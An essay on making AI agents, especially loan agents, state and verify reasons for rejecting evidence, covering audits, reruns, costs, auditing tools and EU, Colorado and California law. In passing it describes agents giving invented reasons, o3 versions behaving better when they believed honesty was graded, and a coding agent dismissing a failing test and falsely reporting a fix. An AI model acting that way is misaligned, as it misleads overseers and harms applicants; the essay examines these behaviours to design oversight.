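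Someone outside the lender's AI team should draw the sample, and only after the agent has filed its reasons. An agent may be more careful if it knows which records someone will check, just as versions of o3 behaved well when they thought a grader rewarded honesty. Checks by the lender's own team may also achieve little. The Board of Veterans' Appeals reported accuracy above 90%, but its own quality reviewers had little effect on appeals.

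### What happens when a record fails

The consequences should depend on what is wrong with the stated reasons. If an entry is missing or would fit any application, the lender should hold back the refusal and have the agent decide again. If repeated reruns contradict a stated reason, a person should review the application from the original documents, and the lender should look for other refusals with the same stated reason. If the sample shows that false reasons are common, the lender should stop using the agent for that type of decision until it passes a new test.

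An agent that makes the second decision with the same file and instructions may well repeat its mistake. Like a court remanding a case, the lender should tell the agent what went wrong, for example that it never addressed the letter, but not which decision the lender would prefer.

Chang and Chang propose that when a record is incomplete or unreadable, a system should never treat it as acceptance and should take no lasting action. This is a sensible default for an agent about to delete files or send money. In lending, it could hurt the applicant, because a bakery left waiting for a loan is no better off than one that was refused. A rule for lending must therefore stop the lender from either refusing or making the loan, and require it to send the application to a person within the normal time limit.

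The lender shouldn't have to grant the loan as a penalty, because that would reward some people who don't qualify, as the Ninth Circuit's "credited as true" rule does. Human review corrects the individual case without assuming that the accountant was right.

The lender should owe all these duties, even if another company built the agent, because the lender chose the agent, wrote its instructions and can switch it off. Software can't pay a fine or be deterred by one. The lender can use its contract to require the developer's help, particularly with keeping the exact version of the model available for reruns.

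### Designs that already exist

Several research groups have designed parts of a system that would require agents to give reasons when they reject evidence. The Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, which *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* introduced in July 2026, comes closest to a duty to respond to evidence.

| Design | Rule it would contribute | Main gap | Tests so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis Evolution Protocol | An agent can change a belief only by logging evidence | The agent certifies its own evidence | Three research tasks in materials science |
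| TRACE | No lasting action without a record | Its checks can't show that a record is true | Worked examples only |
| Brandes's ten questions | A reader must be able to repeat and challenge the decision | A false record can pass | Invented records and 25 real statements |
| Evidence-first verification | A separate checker compares each claim with its source | A true claim may not be the real reason | Personal-assistant tasks and logs of real agent errors |

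Under the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, an agent gives each hypothesis a starting probability. It can change that probability only by attaching evidence and writing a rationale. The software lets it declare a hypothesis supported if the probability is 80% or more, and refuted if it is 20% or less. In one run, the agent gave a 50% chance to a textbook explanation of how certain crystals arrange their atoms, then lowered it to 14% and dropped the explanation as the evidence came in.

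The researchers compared agents using the protocol with agents that only planned and replanned, running each three times on one task with GPT-5.5. The planning agents spent 83% of their classified steps on tests and none on explicit changes of belief. With the protocol, a piece of evidence led directly to a change of belief 78% of the time. Only the agents using the protocol had a tool for recording beliefs, which weakens this evidence. The comparison shows that they used the tool, but it doesn't show that they reached better conclusions.

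Across three tasks, the evidence never overturned a hypothesis that started above 70% probability. The researchers suggest that the agent may have reserved high probabilities for hypotheses that deserved them, or may not have tested those hypotheses hard enough. The first explanation is plausible, since many of these hypotheses combined ideas the agent had already tested. But under the protocol, results from simulations and other analysis change a belief only if the agent certifies them as trustworthy, so an agent could keep a belief by declining to certify results that contradicted it. The researchers propose adding an independent auditor as a next step, though a lender would need one from the start.

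TRACE has fields for source credibility, defeaters (considerations that would undermine the claim) and missing evidence. These fields cover much of the bakery's record. Chang and Chang illustrate TRACE with a flood rescue. A model confidently predicts that a rescue plan will succeed, but its reliability scores suggest it is outside familiar conditions. The system holds the plan, requests a drone observation and then approves a different route. Chang and Chang leave performance testing to future work.

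Brandes's ten questions cover the decision as a whole:

1. What was claimed, and by whom?
2. Why was the claim not already settled?
3. On what material was it decided?
4. Who or what decided?
5. Which rule applied, and how?
6. What status resulted, and how long does it last?
7. What does the status not establish?
8. What must stay true for the status to hold?
9. Can anyone repeat the decision?
10. Where can someone challenge it?

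The record of the accountant's letter covers only some of these. The lender would have to add the lending rule, the model version, the department responsible and an address for complaints.

A record that answers these questions can expose a bad decision. In an example invented by Brandes, a system is meant to flag changes made to clinical trials after patients began to enrol, but it flags a change made before the trial began. Its record is truthful and passes every mechanical check, but a reader can see the mistake by applying the stated rule to the listed dates.

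In evidence-first verification, one model investigates an agent's work and proposes claims, citing a source for each. A separate checker retrieves each source and rejects any claim the source does not support. For claims that need interpretation, a model sees only the claim and the cited passage, so the investigator's opinion can't influence it. In the bakery case, this method could confirm that the file contains no invoice, but confirming that the missing invoice caused the refusal would take a rerun.

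### Can surrounding software help?

Ríos-García and colleagues give a reason to doubt that any of these designs will make agents reason better. In their analysis, the choice of surrounding software explained very little of agents' success. They also gave agents the opening steps of an earlier successful run. One or two steps were enough to improve results on routine tasks such as predicting a material's properties. On tasks that required forming and testing hypotheses, agents improved only when they received nearly the whole solution, which is much more help than a form for recording reasons would give them.

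Tests of the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol support the same conclusion. GPT-5.5 resolved every hypothesis it proposed, while GPT-5.4-mini left an average of 36% open. In one run, GPT-4.1 proposed three hypotheses and ran its computations but never attached a result to any of them, which shows that a weak model can have a form for recording evidence and still not use it.

But the duty doesn't depend on making the agent a better reasoner, because most of the design concerns software that catches errors after the agent makes them. The choice of software matters a great deal. Sanayei and colleagues compared Sauron with other checkers using the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and scored each by its detection rate minus its false-alarm rate. Sauron scored 95 percentage points, while two rivals that also had the full log of the agent's actions scored 67 and 71. On a different set of tasks, Sauron was much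 less accurate without access to the log. A lender should therefore expect more from independent checks than from longer instructions to its agent.

### Costs

The main expense is rerunning decisions. In an invented example, a lender makes 10,000 loan decisions a year, and each run of its agent costs $1 and takes five minutes. Screening flags one decision in five, and each flagged decision has three rejected items to test. The cost of checking claims against their sources, about 12 cents per criterion, comes from Sanayei and colleagues' main test.

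| Step | Number | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Screen every decision with three reruns | 30,000 runs | $30,000 |
| Test the rejected items in 2,000 flagged decisions, with 20 reruns each | 40,000 runs | $40,000 |
| Test 150 stated reasons, with 30 reruns each | 4,500 runs | $4,500 |
| Check ten claims per decision against their sources | 100,000 claims | $12,000 |
| Total | | $86,500 |

That adds about $8.65 per decision to the original $1. It would greatly increase the cost of running the agent but would be small compared with most business loans. Human review would cost extra, though a lender could reduce the total by screening only refusals and large loans. For comparison, a Social Security decision writer spent about eight hours drafting one denial.

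The delay would also be modest for a loan. The reruns can happen in parallel, so screening and item tests would add about ten minutes, and the source checks perhaps another minute. A bank agent that has to block a suspicious card payment within a second can't wait that long, but it could record a short reason first and do the reruns afterwards.

Some agents are harder to rerun than others. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) notes that replay requires restoring the agent's tools to exactly the same state, and that live services and irreversible actions need isolation or a realistic simulation. A loan file is easy to preserve, but rerunning an agent that searched the web would require copies of the pages as they were that day. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) likewise says that testing what information supported a result requires keeping the evidence that was available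 at the time of the run.

Keeping all this material creates a privacy problem, because a loan file may contain bank statements, home addresses and employees' details. Zhao and colleagues recommend that the second record hold only the fields needed for the check, with limits on who can see it and for how long. The outside list could therefore store each document's name, arrival time and hash, while the lender keeps the only full copy. Deleting that copy early would protect the bakery's privacy but make later reruns impossible, so the lender should keep it for at least as long as the bakery has the right to complain.

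The reasons may contain sensitive information. A recorded accusation that the accountant wrote identical letters for every client could damage the accountant's business, and the evidence might come from other applicants' files. The lender could give the bakery the accusation and a count of the letters but withhold the other clients' names. Specific reasons also help forgers, since anyone told that an invoice would secure the loan knows what to fake. The lender would have to verify the invoice with the supplier before relying on it.

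## Whether the duty should be law, and for which agents

A lender could adopt all these checks voluntarily, but the bakery can't force it to. The European Union, Colorado and California already have rules on explaining automated decisions. These rules mostly cover the outcome and the system's role in it, and none expressly requires a reason for rejecting a piece of evidence.

### What the law already requires

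Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk AI system's role in certain decisions about them, and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The right applies only if the decision has legal effects or affects the person about as seriously, and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. A document that would have changed the result is arguably a main element of the decision. But a lender could argue that it had complied by citing low profits and saying that an agent had screened the file.

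Nobody can use this right yet. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but an amendment published nine days earlier postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, those rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the systems that Article 86 covers, such as those used in hiring, education and access to essential services. The European Commission's *AI Omnibus* (2025), a set of slides on the proposed amendment, explains that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply, and that Article 86 therefore has no practical effect before then.

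Even then, the bakery may gain nothing. Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies, notes that AI counts as high-risk if it evaluates the creditworthiness of natural persons, and a bakery run as a company isn't a natural person. A baker who borrows in their own name might have a claim, unless another EU law already entitles them to an explanation. Górski says one does for consumer credit.

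EU data protection law already gives people a right to an explanation, though mainly of decisions made without human involvement. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The court said a complex formula would not be enough, but suggested that it might be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result.

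This ruling comes closest to covering rejected evidence. The explanation must describe what actually happened, so an invented reason would violate the ruling. A lender could also follow the court's suggestion by telling a baker that it would have approved the loan if it had believed the letter. But the suggestion concerns data that the system took into account, so it might not help someone whose letter the agent overlooked.

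### Colorado and California

Colorado replaced its 2024 AI act before the act took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the new law on 14 May 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services. If an automated tool materially influences a decision against someone, the organisation has 30 days to describe the decision and the tool's role in plain language. On request, it must explain how to correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, have a person reconsider the decision. That reviewer must have the power to overturn the decision, must not default to the tool's output, and must consider "relevant, available primary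 evidence". The reviewer would have to consider the accountant's letter, but the statute doesn't require an explanation if they reject it.

The law also exempts tools used solely to summarise or organise information for human review. An agent that left the letter out of its summary could cause a refusal without triggering a duty to explain. Like Article 86, the law protects individuals, so it probably wouldn't cover a bakery run as a company anyway.

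The Colorado Attorney General (2026) proposed rules in August to fill in the statute's details, and revised them in October. The law firm Seyfarth reports that notices would have to give specific principal reasons for the outcome, which the statute doesn't mention. Generic statements about "internal policies" would not be enough, according to MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act*. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* warns that employers could not use a tool if its vendor couldn't supply the principal reasons for an individual result. That restriction could have more effect than the notices, because vendors would have to build explanations into their products or lose customers.

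A statement of principal reasons only has to name factors, as in US credit law, so a lender could comply by naming low profits. In a comment published as Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student, asked for reasons specific to each decision and records of what human reviewers actually considered, which would be closer to a duty to answer evidence. EPIC, a privacy group, also joined two other organisations in asking for stronger rules. The attorney general must adopt final rules by 1 January 2027.

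The affected person can't sue under Colorado's law. The attorney general enforces it as part of the state's consumer protection law, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*. A baker who received a poor explanation could complain, but would depend on the attorney general to act.

California's rules start on the same day. People will be able to ask how a system processed their personal information to produce its output, and how the business used that output (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). The answer might show how an agent assessed a letter. But the rules apply only if the system substantially replaces human decision-making. They don't apply if someone who understands the output reviews it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The rules therefore give a lender a reason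 to have someone read the letter, but not to record why that person rejected it.

### The case for a duty

Kolt and colleagues think reasons matter most when nobody can supervise an expert's decisions as they are made. Government agencies, companies and trustees have wide discretion and often know more than the people they act for, so the law makes them justify their decisions. Kolt and colleagues suggest that AI systems should also have to give legally valid justifications, especially once people can no longer follow the systems' work directly. They also see a moral purpose in giving reasons, because it respects people's autonomy and rationality. But they admit that current methods of explaining AI are often unreliable.

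Their proposal is about how AI systems should be designed, and they distinguish it from laws that bind the companies that build or use those systems. Someone could therefore accept their argument and want developers to make agents give reasons, without supporting a law that requires it.

Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, compares AI systems that help govern AI to government agencies. An agency knows more than the legislature and courts that oversee it, and it may pursue different goals. Judges often can't tell whether its technical decisions are correct, but they can check whether it considered the whole record and gave its true reasons. Caputo would apply similar checks to these AI systems. For example, a system that allocated a company's budget for safety testing would have to explain its choices, and a person would have to approve any large shift. Caputo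 presents these ideas as preliminary and accepts that administrative law doesn't fit many problems in AI governance.

In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo argues that AI systems may become easier to inspect than officials, which would reduce the need for written procedures. For example, researchers might detect signs of pretext in a model's internal activity, or confirm that it considered a particular comment. On this view, a duty to explain rejected evidence could be temporary, but the methods that would replace it aren't reliable enough yet.

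### Results instead of reasons

A lender might prefer to show that its agent makes good decisions, whatever reasons the agent gives. Alex John London argues for this approach in medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors have long used some treatments because they had good evidence that the treatments worked, even though they didn't know how. London thinks that tested accuracy can likewise matter more than an explanation of how an AI system reached its result.

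Testing works well in medicine because researchers can follow the patients. A lender can't find out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so a lending agent could discount every accountant's letter and still have an excellent repayment record. The argument for testing is much stronger for a coding agent, because its user can run the program and see whether it works.

### False reassurance

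Reasons can also make people trust a system that doesn't deserve it. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) warn of this danger in medical AI. They doubt that current methods can reliably explain individual decisions, and recommend testing the systems thoroughly instead. Agents' records pose a similar danger, since human readers missed most of the alterations that Dai and colleagues made to them.

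A law that required reasons but no check on their truth could therefore do harm. Colorado's statute requires notices and human review, but its notice provisions don't require anyone to test whether an explanation is true. Caputo recognises the danger of invented explanations and proposes that explanations cite specific evidence, that someone check the citations against the record, and that testers compare the stated reasons with the system's behaviour in similar cases. Legislators who require reasons should require checks like these in the same law.

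### Cost and speed

Businesses object to the expense. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written to Colorado's officials on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) argues that parts of the October draft are infeasible and go beyond the statute. Crenshaw asks for at least twelve months to comply after the final rules appear, and for a published estimate of the costs. The request for more time is reasonable, because the rules were still in draft less than three months before they were due to take effect. An estimate would also help settle whether the costs are excessive.

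Giving reasons can become burdensome, as it has in government. In Caputo's example, regulators took three years to change one number in an air-quality standard. They processed 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page preamble, although the law requires only a "concise general statement". Caputo argues that AI can avoid this problem only if the burden of oversight grows more slowly than the complexity of the work, and accepts that the proposal fails otherwise.

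A large lender needs barely more random checks on its loan agent than a small one does, but the cost of rerunning every decision rises with the number of decisions. A statute could therefore require random checks from every lender, and require reruns only for refusals and large loans.

A duty to explain could also reduce accuracy if it made lenders abandon good models that they couldn't explain. Reruns lessen this risk because they can test a stated reason without restricting the choice of model. A statute would need an exception for agents that must act within seconds.

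### A higher standard than for people

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that people often demand more transparency from algorithms than human decision-makers can provide. Caputo similarly wants agencies to compare how often AI makes false statements with how often people doing the same work do. The human rate is probably higher than most of us expect.

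Lenders and government agencies must already give reasons when a person decides, so the basic duty holds agents to the same standard. Testing whether those reasons are true holds agents to a higher standard, and one justification is scale. A loan officer with an unfair suspicion of accountants affects only the applications that officer handles, while an agent can apply the same suspicion to every application the lender receives. The lender may also be able to fix the problem for all later applicants by correcting the agent once.

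### Where the legal comparison fails

Lenders and agencies owe reasons to someone who had no part in the decision, and a court or regulator can penalise them for not giving any. Guintchev and colleagues write that reasons in administrative law are meant to help citizens understand decisions so that they can contest them. There is no such outsider when a coding agent dismisses a failing test in its user's private project. The user set the task, sees the result, bears the loss and can discard the work.

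Agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, is a closer model for such agents. Kolt and colleagues suggest borrowing from it, for example to decide when an AI agent should ask for clarification. American law generally requires human agents to pass on facts they know the person they act for would want. Under a similar rule, the coding agent would have to tell its user, but nobody else, about the failing test. A company could put that rule in its contract with the agent's supplier, without a new statute.

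The same software can need different rules in different settings. A research agent might summarise medical studies for a curious user or for an insurer deciding whether to pay for a patient's treatment. The patient could lose the treatment because the agent left out a study, and may never see the summary. Whether the law applies should therefore depend on who bears the consequences, not on whether the product is called a research tool.

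The comparison with government is also imperfect for a loan agent, because a refused borrower can try another lender, while someone refused a public benefit usually has nowhere else to go. But if many lenders bought the same agent, it could reject the bakery's evidence from its accountant at each of them without explanation.

### Comparing the options

Suppose three agents each reject important evidence. A loan agent discounts an accountant's letter. A research agent omits a trial that found no benefit from a drug. A coding agent dismisses a failing test as unreliable and reports that it has fixed the bug.

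| Option | Loan agent | Research agent | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new duty | The applicant may learn only that profits were too low | The reader may never hear of the trial | The user may find the fault by running the tests |
| Voluntary standard | Applicants don't choose the lender's software, so they can't insist on it | Journals and clients can insist on it | Buyers can choose a tool that follows it |
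| Duty on request | Helps applicants who know what to ask about | Helps readers who suspect that a trial is missing | Adds little, since the user can already ask |
| Duty for decisions about people's rights or money | Covers the refusal | Applies if someone uses the report to decide a person's case | Rarely applies |
| General duty | Covers the refusal | May require reasons for hundreds of search results | May require reasons for every test and warning set aside |

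Medical research already has a voluntary standard for rejected evidence. PRISMA, a guideline for reporting reviews of research, recommends citing studies that appeared to qualify but were excluded, and explaining why. Many journals ask authors to follow it. A research agent could produce the same kind of list, and a client could make it a condition of accepting the report. The client should also ask for the agent's search terms, to judge what the list might have missed.

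A voluntary standard is less promising for lending, because applicants have no equivalent of a journal editor to insist that lenders follow it. Without that pressure, lenders could disclose as little as the large online platforms that left every optional field blank.

Giving reasons only on request would take less work than explaining every rejection, but it works only if the applicant suspects a problem. The bakery can ask what happened to the letter it sent, but a job applicant may not know that an agent misread a former employer's confidential reference. The organisation would also have to record its reasons when it decides, so that it couldn't invent them after a request. Colorado's law requires organisations to keep compliance records for three years, but it doesn't specifically require them to record what they did with each piece of evidence.

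The best option for the loan agent is a legal duty covering decisions about people's rights or money. A refusal would automatically name any material evidence the agent rejected and give the reason. The applicant could then ask for the full record and a rerun. Colorado's list of covered fields is a sensible starting point, but the law should also cover agents that summarise files for human decision-makers, since what they omit can decide the case. It should also protect small businesses, as US credit law does.

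A general legal duty would in principle cover every harmful omission, but it would produce far more reasons than anyone could read, and many would probably be as vague as the platforms' statements. Contracts and professional standards are a better fit for most coding and research agents, because the people who rely on their work can usually demand an explanation or check the result.

The main exception is an agent about to do something irreversible to other people. Suppose a coding agent prepares to delete customers' records after dismissing a warning that the database is still in use. The customers haven't applied for anything, so a law about refusals may not protect them, and a notice within 30 days would come too late. Before deleting anything, the agent should have to show the warning to a person and explain why it dismissed it.
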